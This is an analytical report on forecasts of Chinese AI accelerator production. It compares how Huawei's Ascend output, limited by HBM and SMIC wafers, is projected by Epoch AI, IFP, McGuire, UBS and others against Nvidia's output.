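Patel and colleagues forecast that a shortage of HBM would limit Huawei's Ascend output much more in 2026 than in 2025. They estimated that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 with enough HBM, but expected it to make only 805,000, about a third fewer. For 2026, they forecast that logic supply would exceed memory supply by so much that SMIC could lose 90% of its Ascend wafers without reducing the number of finished accelerators.

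The precision an analyst needs also depends on the question. Even with memory and packaging yield both at the high ends of their ranges, the example line makes 540,000 accelerators, or 270,000 H100e. That is just over 1% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. The uncertainty hardly affects that comparison, but it would matter a great deal to a Chinese company that had ordered 300,000 accelerators from the line.

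### Why best guesses overstate output

At full capacity, the example line is short of memory in every combination of the table's values. The memory and logic limits are much closer in the line's first year. With the same ranges and a five-month lag, logic would limit output in just over a quarter of random draws.

When either input could run out first, a model that uses only best guesses tends to overstate output. Suppose that logic is equally likely to allow 200,000 or 400,000 accelerators, and that the same is true of memory. The average for each is 300,000, so a model fed with averages predicts 300,000. But there are four equally likely outcomes:

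| | Memory for 200,000 | Memory for 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Logic for 200,000** | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| **Logic for 400,000** | 200,000 | 400,000 |

Average output is only 250,000, so the model's prediction is 20% too high. Output is high only when both inputs are plentiful. In general, if *L* and *M* are the numbers of accelerators that logic and memory allow, and *E* means the average,

$$E[\min(L, M)] \leq \min(E[L],\ E[M])$$

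Adding packaging as a third input with the same two possibilities lowers the average to 225,000, because only one of the eight outcomes reaches 400,000. The bias is largest when the limits are close together and uncertain, and it disappears when one input is certain to run out first.

This affects Epoch AI's projections to 2028, which are upper limits because they assume HBM always runs out first. Even if the HBM forecast is right on average, the output forecast will be somewhat too high. The bias is probably small for 2026, when HBM is very scarce, and could grow as CXMT expands. Epoch AI also notes that Huawei could pair more computing power with each gigabyte of memory, which would take more logic per chip and could shift the bottleneck to SMIC's wafers.

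### Inputs that change together

The simulation above assumed independent errors, but one event can affect several inputs. For example, TrendForce expects that losing the original suppliers' maintenance for China's lithography machines could reduce operating efficiency, yield and capacity utilisation in the long run.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that servicing stops, which would cut both wafers and good dies per wafer by 30%. Output with plentiful memory would then fall by about half, from 2.4 million accelerators to 1.18 million. A simulation that gave each cut its own independent 10% chance would produce both together in only 1% of draws, a tenth of the assumed probability. To avoid this error, the simulation can first draw whether servicing continues, then draw wafers and yield from ranges that fit that case.

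The size of the effect is hard to estimate. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a congressional subcommittee that China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an expert who says the machines need ASML's maintenance about every six months, and concludes that without it the fleet would degrade significantly within a year. McGuire and CNAS were both arguing for tighter controls, so they had a reason to stress China's dependence. By contrast, Hindustan Times quotes a pseudonymous lithography veteran who expects Shanghai Aishengna to take over the machines and perhaps hire ASML's local staff.

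The question became more pressing in December 2026, when Congress was weeks from deciding whether to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would give allied countries eight months to comply. If it passed, servicing might continue until the second half of 2027, and because of the production lag, most of the effect on finished accelerators would come in 2028.

A servicing ban could also reduce the supply of memory, because CXMT uses immersion scanners. Output could then fall even if Huawei had far more logic dies than it needed. In the two-by-two example, if logic and memory were always both high or both low, the average would return to 300,000 and the bias would disappear. But the forecast would be less certain, because outputs of 200,000 and 400,000 would be equally likely.

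Some inputs move in opposite directions. A fab that expands quickly has many new machines and inexperienced staff, so its yield may fall as its wafer count rises. A simulation that draws wafer count and yield independently will sometimes combine the highest wafer counts with the best yields, so its highest forecasts will be too high.

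## What the published national projections assume

Projections of national output are hard to compare because analysts use "domestic" in at least four ways. They may count the accelerators that a country's companies design, those its factories make, those made wholly from local parts, or all the computing power its users can access.

### What counts as domestic

IFP's American total covers every accelerator that a US company designs, wherever it is made. TSMC makes the vast majority of them in Taiwan. It now also produces Blackwell chips in Arizona, but IFP gives no volume for that plant. Counting only accelerators made in the US would give a small fraction of the total. Counting only those made entirely from American parts might give a figure below China's, because most HBM comes from South Korea and TSMC does nearly all the packaging.

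The right definition of domestic output depends on the question. US officials can restrict sales of American-designed chips wherever TSMC makes them, so counting output by the designer's country suits a debate about export controls. That count wouldn't help estimate how much output would remain if Taiwan's factories stopped.

For Huawei, the choice changes Epoch AI's 2026 estimate sevenfold:

| What the count includes | H100e |
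|---|---|
| All the Ascends Huawei makes in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Only those with memory that could be Chinese | 500,000 |
| Only those with Chinese HBM | 120,000 |

Chinese users have access to far more computing power than this. In October 2026 IFP put the total at 4.6 million H100e, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That total covers Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent remotely. IFP expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65%. These totals are stocks built up over several years, so they can't be compared directly with a single year's production.

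Other estimates of the stock are lower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have 4.6 million accelerators at the end of 2025. This is the same number as IFP's, but it counts individual accelerators, including weak ones, rather than H100e.

IFP forecasts that remote access will grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. This part of its forecast may already be out of date, because in November 2026 the United States began to require a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply.

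The same rule tightened checks on chips that foreign foundries make for Chinese designers. ChinaTalk cites a *Financial Times* report that TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. Any data-centre chips in those shipments would be domestic designs made by foreign foundries.

Smuggling also affects the counts. Smuggled accelerators add to the computing power Chinese users have but not to Chinese output, so they don't belong in a projection of output. Smuggled HBM adds to both once Huawei packages it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e of finished chips into China by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's computing power at the time.

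### Starting from chip counts

McGuire's projection, from December 2025, is the simplest. It doesn't model wafers or memory. It sets a number of accelerators for each year and multiplies by their advertised performance:

| Accelerators | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |

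The median case starts at the top of the public estimates for 2025, and the high case is twice the median. The projection assumes that half of Huawei's accelerators in 2026 are 910Cs and half are 950s, and that all are 950s in 2027. Nvidia's count starts from a statement by Jensen Huang and is assumed to grow by 50% a year. Each new Nvidia chip is assumed to make up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second.

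In the median case, Huawei produces under 3% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 1% in 2027. In the high case, the 2026 share is 4% in some passages and about 5% in another. The inputs support the lower figure. Two million accelerators, half of each kind, come to 1.3 million H100e. If Nvidia's chips in 2026 are 80% B300s and 20% Rubins, and Rubin performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's total by TPP is

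$$\frac{5.4 \text{ million} \times 60{,}000 + 1.35 \text{ million} \times 140{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 32 \text{ million H100e}$$

Huawei's share is then 4% in the high case and 2% in the median case.

Huawei's share falls in 2027 even though the number of chips it makes doubles. Its computing power grows by only about 54% because it switches entirely to the 950, which has a lower TPP than the 910C. Nvidia's computing power nearly triples, because Rubin replaces the B300 and the number of chips grows by half. Huawei's projected share therefore depends at least as much on Nvidia's roadmap as on what happens in Chinese factories.

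### Working back from revenue

IFP based its October 2025 estimate for the United States on analysts' forecast of Nvidia's revenue for the financial year ending in January 2026, attributing $154.7 billion of it to data-centre computing. It used an average Blackwell price of $45,796 and a report that 80% of the chips sold were Blackwells. That gave 2.97 million Blackwells and 743,000 H100s, or 2.31 million B300e in total.

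IFP estimated the national total by dividing Nvidia's figure by 0.63, Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging in 2025. This assumes other American designers get as much computing power out of each packaging wafer as Nvidia does. The total for 2025 came to 3.67 million B300e.

The better-known 2026 figure has a weaker basis. IFP added Nvidia's 2025 output to the chips already in use, which gave a stock of 3.34 million B300e, and assumed that this stock would grow 2.3-fold during 2026. The increase is Nvidia's output for the year:

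$$\frac{2.3 \times 3.34 - 3.34}{0.63} = \frac{4.34}{0.63} \approx 6.89 \text{ million B300e} \approx 26.1 \text{ million H100e}$$

Revenue enters this calculation only through the starting stock. A growth factor of 2.5 instead of 2.3 would raise the 2026 figure by 15%.

Epoch AI expects 23 million H100e from Nvidia alone in 2026, while IFP's total of 26.1 million includes only 16.4 million from Nvidia. The real difference is larger, because IFP's unit weights the B300 more heavily for its 4-bit arithmetic than Epoch AI's does.

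A newer forecast suggests Nvidia will ship more chips in 2026 than either Epoch AI or McGuire assumed. UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* reports that on 1 December 2026 DIGITIMES put shipments of AI accelerators at 15.8 million in 2026 and 26 million in 2027. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's shipments to grow 11.7% in 2027 and make up 33.1% of that year's total. These figures imply that Nvidia ships about 7.7 million accelerators in 2026, compared with 5.9 million in Epoch AI's estimate and 6.75 million in McGuire's. Although Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, estimates of its 2026 computing output thus run from 16 million to 32 million H100e.

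DIGITIMES also thinks that smuggling, rented chips and Chinese-owned data centres abroad bring China's share of Nvidia's data-centre business to between 15% and 25%, although Nvidia reports 2.2%. That range looks high for 2026, because 15% of Epoch AI's 23 million H100e would be 3.5 million in a single year, three-quarters of all the compute IFP thought Chinese users could access.

### IFP's estimate for China

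For Chinese output in 2026, IFP averaged two published estimates for Huawei, 62,000 B300e from SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg. It then added 50% for other Chinese designers, based on Bernstein's figures for 2025. The result was 167,000 B300e, or about 630,000 H100e.

The average is the midpoint between a company's target and a limit set by memory supply, so it doesn't describe any particular situation. The target is Huawei's plan, which Bloomberg had reported and RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* gives as 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across all models. If the remaining 400,000 dies go into 910Bs, the plan comes to almost exactly 160,000 B300e. SemiAnalysis's figure corresponds to about 290,000 910Cs, roughly the number it thought Chinese HBM could support.

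IFP's headline result is that the United States would get 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no chips to China and nobody smuggled any. This is lower than the 41 you get by dividing the two output figures, because IFP assumes that American users get only 75% of the American-designed chips and users in partner countries get the rest. IFP has also published a range of 21 to 49 for the American advantage, depending on whether it counts Blackwell's 8-bit or 4-bit performance.

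### Working forward from memory

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and Huawei's output from their supply of HBM. For Nvidia, it takes SemiAnalysis's figures for the wafers that memory makers worldwide devote to HBM and assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of that HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028. For Huawei, it adds up the memory sources described earlier. It estimates that Huawei makes 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and at most 6% at the edges of its confidence intervals.

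Its projection to 2028 drops the foreign stockpile, smuggled HBM and the 950PR, and counts only accelerators with Chinese HBM. On that basis, Huawei's output rises from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028, while Nvidia's approaches 100 million.

Epoch AI splits this gap into Nvidia's lead in usable HBM and its lead in computing power per gigabyte. Usable HBM is memory that ends up in a working accelerator, so Nvidia's lead in it reflects stacking and packaging yields as well as the number of HBM wafers.

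For 2026, Huawei's 240,000 accelerators, with 96 GB of memory each, have 23 million GB in total. Nvidia's have 73 times as much, or about 1.7 billion GB. Nvidia's chips also average 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte as the 950DT, which provides 0.0053 H100e per gigabyte. Nvidia's total compute is therefore 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200, times Huawei's. In 2028, Nvidia has 11 times the memory and 9 times the compute per gigabyte, so the ratio is about 100.

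IFP found a similar ratio for HBM in 2026, about 70, but it compared all the HBM made outside China with all of CXMT's. The two ratios are close only by coincidence, because Nvidia uses about half of the world's HBM and Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's model is about half of IFP's figure for CXMT.

The projected narrowing of Huawei's memory supply gap from 73-fold to 11-fold assumes that its domestic supply reaches about 270 million GB in 2028, nearly 12 times the 2026 figure. This total is derived from Epoch AI's statement that ten times the 2028 supply would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. Most of the increase comes from additional wafers. If capacity grows steadily between SemiAnalysis's year-end figures, Huawei gets the output of about 540,000 HBM wafers in 2028. With an 80% packaging yield, it needs about 14 million stacks of 24 GB, or 26 from each wafer. That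 is 39% of the 66 stacks that would fit on the example wafer used earlier, up from 24% in 2026.

CXMT would therefore have to improve its yield a good deal, but not to SK hynix's level of about 70%. Denser memory dies would reduce the improvement needed.

Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte depends heavily on Rubin Ultra, the chip that Epoch AI expects to make up most of Nvidia's 2028 production. Nvidia hasn't settled how much memory the chip will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, but recent reports mention versions with as little as 192 GB. If performance stayed the same, the smaller version would raise Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte by a third, and the total gap would grow from a factor of 100 to about 130. Epoch AI says the gap stays above a factor of 20 even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

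It also tested whether smuggling could change the conclusion. If smuggling added ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028, Huawei would make about 11 million H100e, still only 11% of Nvidia's output. This assumption is extreme because Nvidia has 11 times Huawei's supply and uses 44% of the world's HBM, so smugglers would have to divert about 40% of the world's HBM to China. At the $4,000 per unit that the Shenzhen broker quoted, the smuggled HBM would cost more than $400 billion.

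### Huawei in 2030

Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 is a rough calculation separate from its main model. It assumes that Chinese memory makers start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times the level Epoch AI expects at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980. This chip has no published specifications, and Epoch AI supposes that it performs 16,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and has 384 GB of memory.

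Huawei's projected 2030 output is 12 to 18 million H100e, which would be 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output. Compared with Nvidia's 2030 output, the percentage would be lower if Nvidia keeps growing.

The wafer assumption is generous. Epoch AI cites estimates of 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month for all of China by the end of 2030, which would lower the result to between 8 and 13 million H100e. Morgan Stanley expects CXMT to have up to 500,000 a month by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Using a fifth of those for HBM gives 100,000, which matches SemiAnalysis's forecast for that year. The optimistic case requires six times as many by 2030, from CXMT and its smaller Chinese rivals. The 2026 starting point is also a forecast, since Chinese HBM had not reached volume production by late November.

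The chip assumption matters nearly as much. If the 980 runs at half its 4-bit rate in 8-bit arithmetic, it is worth about 4 H100e, or 0.0105 H100e per gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei in 2028 imply only about 0.0037. Huawei would have to get almost three times as much computing power from each gigabyte within two years. Otherwise, the same memory would support only 4 to 6 million H100e. Epoch AI calls the 980's memory capacity highly uncertain.

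### More expansive forecasts

In September 2026, Huawei moved up the launch of its next generation of Ascend chips. The 960DT, the training chip, is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. The new 960DT date is three quarters earlier than the one in McGuire's analysis. Peddie (*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026) notes that Huawei also admitted it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

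The new schedule changes some projections much more than others. On Huawei's roadmap, the 960 has twice the performance of the 950. If half of the 4 million accelerators in McGuire's high case for 2027 were 960s, Huawei's output would rise by 50%, to 3 million H100e. In a model limited by memory, an earlier 960 would give customers a better chip, but the same HBM would not produce more H100e. The chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2028, mainly 960s, give less computing power per gigabyte than the 96 GB version of the 950DT. Foreign memory could make an increase possible, and Huawei reportedly expects to use a lot of it in the 960DT.

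Wafer targets can also overstate accelerator output. If China reached its reported goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a month and used them all for chips like the 950, it could make 24 million accelerators a year, at 20 per wafer. At 96 GB each, those would need 2.3 billion GB of HBM, 100 times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese makers in 2026. The goal is a poor guide to accelerator output unless memory supply grows with it or designers do without HBM.

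Some forecasts start from demand. In *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, James (2026) describes a draft plan for a national data center network that would use 80% domestic chips, and warns that limited chip production could delay its completion beyond 2028. The 80% requirement guarantees buyers for Chinese chips but doesn't provide the wafers or memory needed to make them.

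The Swiss bank UBS gives the most detailed of the higher forecasts. According to World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*, UBS expects Chinese companies' shipments of AI accelerators to grow nearly sixfold between 2025 and 2030, to more than 10 million. This must be an annual figure, because the research firm IDC counted about 1.65 million shipments in 2025, and six times that is 9.9 million. UBS also expects Chinese chips to have 88% of the domestic market in 2028. That share could rise without any increase in output if the United States allowed fewer exports to China.

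UBS's projection of 10 million accelerators a year could be compatible with Epoch AI's optimistic case, which implies only 3 to 4.5 million Ascend 980s. UBS covers every Chinese designer and doesn't specify how powerful the chips will be. Ten million accelerators with 96 GB of memory each would need about 1 billion GB, less than Huawei alone gets in Epoch AI's case, but with 384 GB each they would need 3.8 billion GB, more than twice Huawei's supply.

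Morgan Stanley expects China's domestic AI chip market to reach $67 billion by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Spread over UBS's 10 million accelerators, that is $6,700 each, a third of the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Either most of those accelerators are small and cheap, or the two banks disagree about the size of the market.

A forecast from a Chinese government research centre is also hard to reconcile with 10 million powerful accelerators. The centre's deputy head said that China's installed AI computing power had reached 2,592 exaflops in September 2026 and would be close to 10,000 by 2030, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. If those are 16-bit operations, the stock would grow from 2.6 million to about 10 million H100e. UBS's 10 million accelerators would add 5 million H100e in 2030 alone if they were no better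 than a 950, and 40 million if they matched Epoch AI's assumed 980.

Digital Citizen's *China's Domestic Chip Shipments Could Reach 5 Million Units in 2026* gives an even faster timetable but doesn't name the forecaster. The figure in its title covers a broader category than AI chips. The article's forecast for AI chips alone doesn't reach 5 million until 2028. That is close to UBS's path, on which Chinese companies would ship 4.9 million in 2028 if shipments grew at a constant rate from IDC's 2025 count to 10 million in 2030.

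### Exchanging the inputs

The people making these projections have different interests. McGuire wants the United States to keep its export controls and opposes selling the H200 to China. IFP opposed sales of the B30A, a version of Blackwell proposed for China, and wants a complete ban on selling immersion scanners to China. Both McGuire's and IFP's arguments are stronger if China makes few chips. Epoch AI doesn't recommend a policy, though it attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls. UBS writes for investors and picks out two Chinese chip companies, Cambricon and Biren.

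One way to test for bias is to combine each estimate of Huawei's 2026 output with the others' estimates for Nvidia:

| Huawei's output, in H100e | Nvidia at 16.4 million (IFP) | Nvidia at 23 million (Epoch AI) | Nvidia at 32 million (McGuire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420,000 (IFP) | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 660,000 (McGuire, median) | 4.0% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 880,000 (Epoch AI) | 5.4% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 1.3 million (McGuire, high) | 8.0% | 5.7% | 4.1% |

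Huawei is far behind in every combination. McGuire didn't rely only on low estimates for Huawei either, since the high case has a third more accelerators than Epoch AI's median. IFP's estimate looks too low, because its figure for all of China, 630,000 H100e, is well below Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone.

The choice of which chip designers to count matters more. McGuire counted only Nvidia and Huawei, and argued that including the rest would probably widen the American lead. In an example for 2025 that McGuire gives, Cambricon would add 12% to Huawei's computing power, while Google would add 34% to Nvidia's.

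More recent counts don't support that argument. Huawei had 28% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, and all Chinese companies together had about 64%, according to IDC figures reported by World Journal. The other Chinese companies therefore shipped about 1.3 times as many accelerators as Huawei. DIGITIMES's forecast implies that Nvidia makes about half of the world's accelerators in 2026. Including the other designers roughly doubles both countries' totals, so the ratio between them changes little. These figures count chips, though, and many of the smaller Chinese companies' chips are probably weaker than Huawei's.

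IFP's 31-fold American advantage shrinks a lot under this test. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100e, as Epoch AI estimates, and the other Chinese companies together make 1.3 times that amount, China produces about 2 million H100e and the advantage falls to about 10-fold. In one of IFP's export scenarios, B30A sales to China account for 16% of American AI chip revenue and reduce the lead from 31-fold to 3.3-fold. With the higher Chinese output, the same sales would reduce it from 10-fold to 2.7-fold. Since the sales would still remove most of the lead, IFP's case against them doesn't depend on the 31-fold figure.

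McGuire's argument about the H200 also holds up. McGuire calculated that if China were sold 3 million H200s in 2026, its own factories could not produce as much computing power in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the sale would equal 3 million H100e. UBS's growth path reaches 4.9 million accelerators in 2028, which is 2.5 million H100e if they perform like the 950 and 4.9 million if they perform like the 960. Even this optimistic forecast of Chinese production passes 3 million H100e at about the time McGuire expected.

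Epoch AI's conclusion that Huawei won't catch up by 2030 is the most sensitive to different assumptions, because its inputs vary most between projections. If Chinese companies shipped 10 million accelerators as powerful as the assumed 980, they would produce 40 million H100e, or 40% of Nvidia's 2028 output, which is short of parity but far above 1%. That would take more than twice the memory in Epoch AI's optimistic case, which already goes well beyond most forecasts of Chinese DRAM capacity. Chinese companies would need much better HBM yields, many more immersion scanners, or a way to build powerful accelerators with ordinary memory. UBS also recognises that supply is a constraint, and says that a Chinese chip company's most important strength over the next year or two will be its ability to secure foundry capacity and key components.

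## Why modelled capacity and observed production differ

SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025. Suppose SMIC had run at that rate all year and put Huawei's 910C dies on every wafer. With 24 good dies per wafer (80 at a 30% yield), two dies per accelerator and an 80% packaging yield, Huawei could have made

$$\frac{45{,}000 \times 12 \times 24}{2} \times 0.8 \approx 5.2 \text{ million accelerators}$$

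Analysts mostly agree on why modelled capacity and observed production differ, but not on how much each reason matters. Their estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to just over 800,000 accelerators. The most recent counts put actual output at about 800,000, and TSMC may have made the logic dies in most of those.

### Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output

The low estimates came from the US government and from people who knew Huawei's plans. Analysts' estimates were roughly two to four times as high, and the counts published in 2026 agree with the analysts. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) reports an IDC survey finding that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips. Particle News, citing Bloomberg, reports that Huawei aimed to double 910C output to about 600,000 in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in 2025.

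| Date | Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Mizuho | over 700,000 | Ascend 910 series |
| June 2025 | US Commerce Department, via McGuire | 200,000 | AI chips made in China |
| 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans, via McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | Huawei's planned output |
| Sept 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Ascends with TSMC or SMIC dies |
| Late 2025 | Bloomberg, via Particle News | about 300,000 (implied) | 910Cs only |
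| Dec 2025 | McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 910Cs, as a deliberately high assumption |
| April 2026 | IDC, via Khaleej Times | 812,000 | Huawei AI chips shipped |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascends produced |

Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 is closer to Mizuho's estimate than it looks, because it leaves out the 910B. IFP gives Bloomberg's total for all Ascends in 2025 as 95,000 B300-equivalents. IFP counts five 910Cs as one B300-equivalent, so the 910Cs account for 60,000 of that total. If the rest were 910Bs, at about 0.09 B300-equivalents each, Huawei made roughly 400,000 of them and about 700,000 accelerators in all, which is in line with Mizuho's estimate.

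The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 is harder to reconcile with the others, and Patel and colleagues thought it was far too low. It could be about right if the department counted only accelerators with Chinese-made logic dies. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get 600,000 to 650,000 of those dies in 2025, enough for about 250,000 910Cs.

McGuire seems to have misreported SemiAnalysis's estimate. McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 accelerators because of an HBM shortage. The September 2025 report by Patel and colleagues gives 805,000 accelerators for 2025 and forecasts 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. The 1.5 million also appears to be a count of accelerators rather than dies, since Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies, enough for nearly 1.5 million accelerators. McGuire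 may have used a different SemiAnalysis publication, but the figures fit this one if the year and the unit were mixed up.

McGuire describes 800,000 910Cs as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published a slightly higher number three months earlier. The main conclusion still holds, because McGuire calculated that even that many would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025.

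### The TSMC die bank

Huawei entered 2025 with a large stockpile of dies. TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for it in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US export controls. According to Epoch AI, Sophgo was a shell company through which Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers in 2024. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after one of the diverted dies was discovered.

The same die works in both the 910B and the 910C, so it's possible to estimate how far the bank would stretch. Patel and colleagues put 653,000 910Cs in their total for 2025. If the other 152,000 Ascends were 910Bs, and 80% of packages worked, the year's output used

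$$\frac{653{,}000 \times 2 + 152{,}000}{0.8} \approx 1.8 \text{ million dies}$$

They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs. These required between 0.6 million dies, if all were 910Bs, and 0.95 million, if nearly half were 910Cs. Shipments in 2024 and 2025 therefore used at most 2.8 million dies, slightly fewer than TSMC had supplied, so Huawei could have made them all without any SMIC dies. McGuire suggests this may be close to what happened.

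Shipments can mislead analysts who ignore the die bank about how much SMIC produces. At 24 good dies per wafer, 1.8 million dies in a year would take about 6,300 wafers a month, close to Morgan Stanley's estimate of 7,000 for SMIC's AI wafers in 2025. If most of the dies came from Taiwan, the match is a coincidence and does not support the estimate.

The die bank also provides some evidence of how much SMIC produced. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. If SMIC had added 2.5 million dies in 2025, Huawei would have ended the year with at least 2.6 million in storage, far more than it had the memory to use by June. With JP Morgan's lower figure for Chinese fabs, the stock at the end of 2025 would be between 0.7 and 1.1 million dies. Epoch AI's forecast of 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026 would need about 1.1 million. JP Morgan's figure therefore fits that expectation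 better, although Huawei could have used the TSMC dies first and stored SMIC's.

### What the teardowns found

The only direct evidence of where Ascend dies are made comes from laboratory teardowns. In October 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that the Canadian firm TechInsights had found a TSMC-made 910B in one of Huawei's accelerators. A year later, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had again found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, along with an older type of HBM and parts from Samsung and SK hynix. Particle News identifies the memory as HBM2E and adds that both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 export controls.

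People still described the 910C as Chinese-made after these findings. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* covers the teardown but states that Huawei is producing the chip at SMIC. The teardown doesn't support that claim, though it may be true. IFP pointed out in October 2025 that projections of Chinese output generally relied on models of manufacturing capacity, and that there was no direct evidence that China had ever made Huawei's AI chips domestically.

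A few samples can't establish what share of Ascends contain TSMC dies, because laboratories test whatever chips they can buy, possibly from a single shipment. If half of all 910Cs had SMIC dies, five samples would all have TSMC dies only 3% of the time, but that calculation assumes the samples were chosen at random. Chips bought by October 2025 also might not represent what Huawei was making by the end of that year.

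No laboratory appears to have published a teardown of an Ascend with SMIC-made dies since then. The later teardowns of SMIC's work cover a phone chip, the Kirin 9030. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, December 2025) established that SMIC makes the chip on its N+3 process, and SemiAnalysis later compared it with one from TSMC. These teardowns show that N+3 works well enough for a commercial phone, but they provide no evidence about the yield of a much larger Ascend die.

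The Ascend 950 should make SMIC's contribution easier to see. It uses a new, smaller die, so Huawei can't build it from the old TSMC stock. If Huawei ships its planned 750,000 950PRs, it will need about 1.9 million recently made dies, and a single teardown could show whether they come from SMIC.

### Where the capacity went

Most of the gap between 5.2 million and 800,000 accelerators comes from how SMIC used its wafers. Morgan Stanley's estimates imply that about 50,000 wafers carried AI dies in 2025, 9% of the 540,000 in the opening calculation. At the same yields, those wafers would make only 480,000 910Cs. Phone chips and other products took much of the rest. Some of the capacity also didn't exist for most of the year, because 45,000 wafers a month was the year-end rate. Nikkei's lower figure suggests SMIC may never have reached it.

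There was not enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all the available dies. On Patel and colleagues' figures, the shortage kept Huawei from making 370,000 Ascends in 2025, so a model based on SMIC's wafers could estimate dies correctly and still overestimate accelerator output by nearly half. Foreign dies have the opposite effect, because they let Huawei make more accelerators than SMIC's wafers alone would allow.

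Manufacturing delays also make modelled capacity hard to compare with observed production, partly because "mass production" can refer to different stages. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the 950PR entered mass production in March 2026. If SMIC started the first large batches of wafers that month, and JP Morgan is right that an Ascend takes about eight months to make, Huawei would have finished those chips around November. If March was when packaging began, customers could have received them months earlier. Tom's Hardware says that Huawei planned full-scale shipments for the second half of the year, which doesn't settle which stage began in March.

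The number of accelerators also depends on which model Huawei builds. A 910C has twice the dies and twice the HBM of a 910B. Huawei could have used the dies and memory in the 805,000 Ascends of 2025 to make 1.46 million 910Bs instead, with about the same total computing power. A forecast of units can therefore be wrong by 80% even if its wafer and memory figures are all correct.

Production and shipments can differ when output is growing fast, but sources often treat them as the same thing. Patel and colleagues describe Huawei's 2024 production as units shipped, and Epoch AI compares Huawei's production of Ascends with Nvidia's chip sales. If Huawei makes 1.5 million Ascends a year, a month of unsold output is 125,000 accelerators. Exports could widen the difference, since IDC's survey covers the Chinese market and Huawei is exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, according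 to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

Political and commercial interests may also influence the estimates. The Commerce Department's low estimate in June 2025 supported the view that export controls were working. Six months later, the same administration cited Huawei's growing strength as a reason to allow H200 sales, and a higher estimate would have supported that argument. Patel and colleagues want tighter controls on HBM, and their forecast that Ascend output would collapse without foreign memory strengthens their case.

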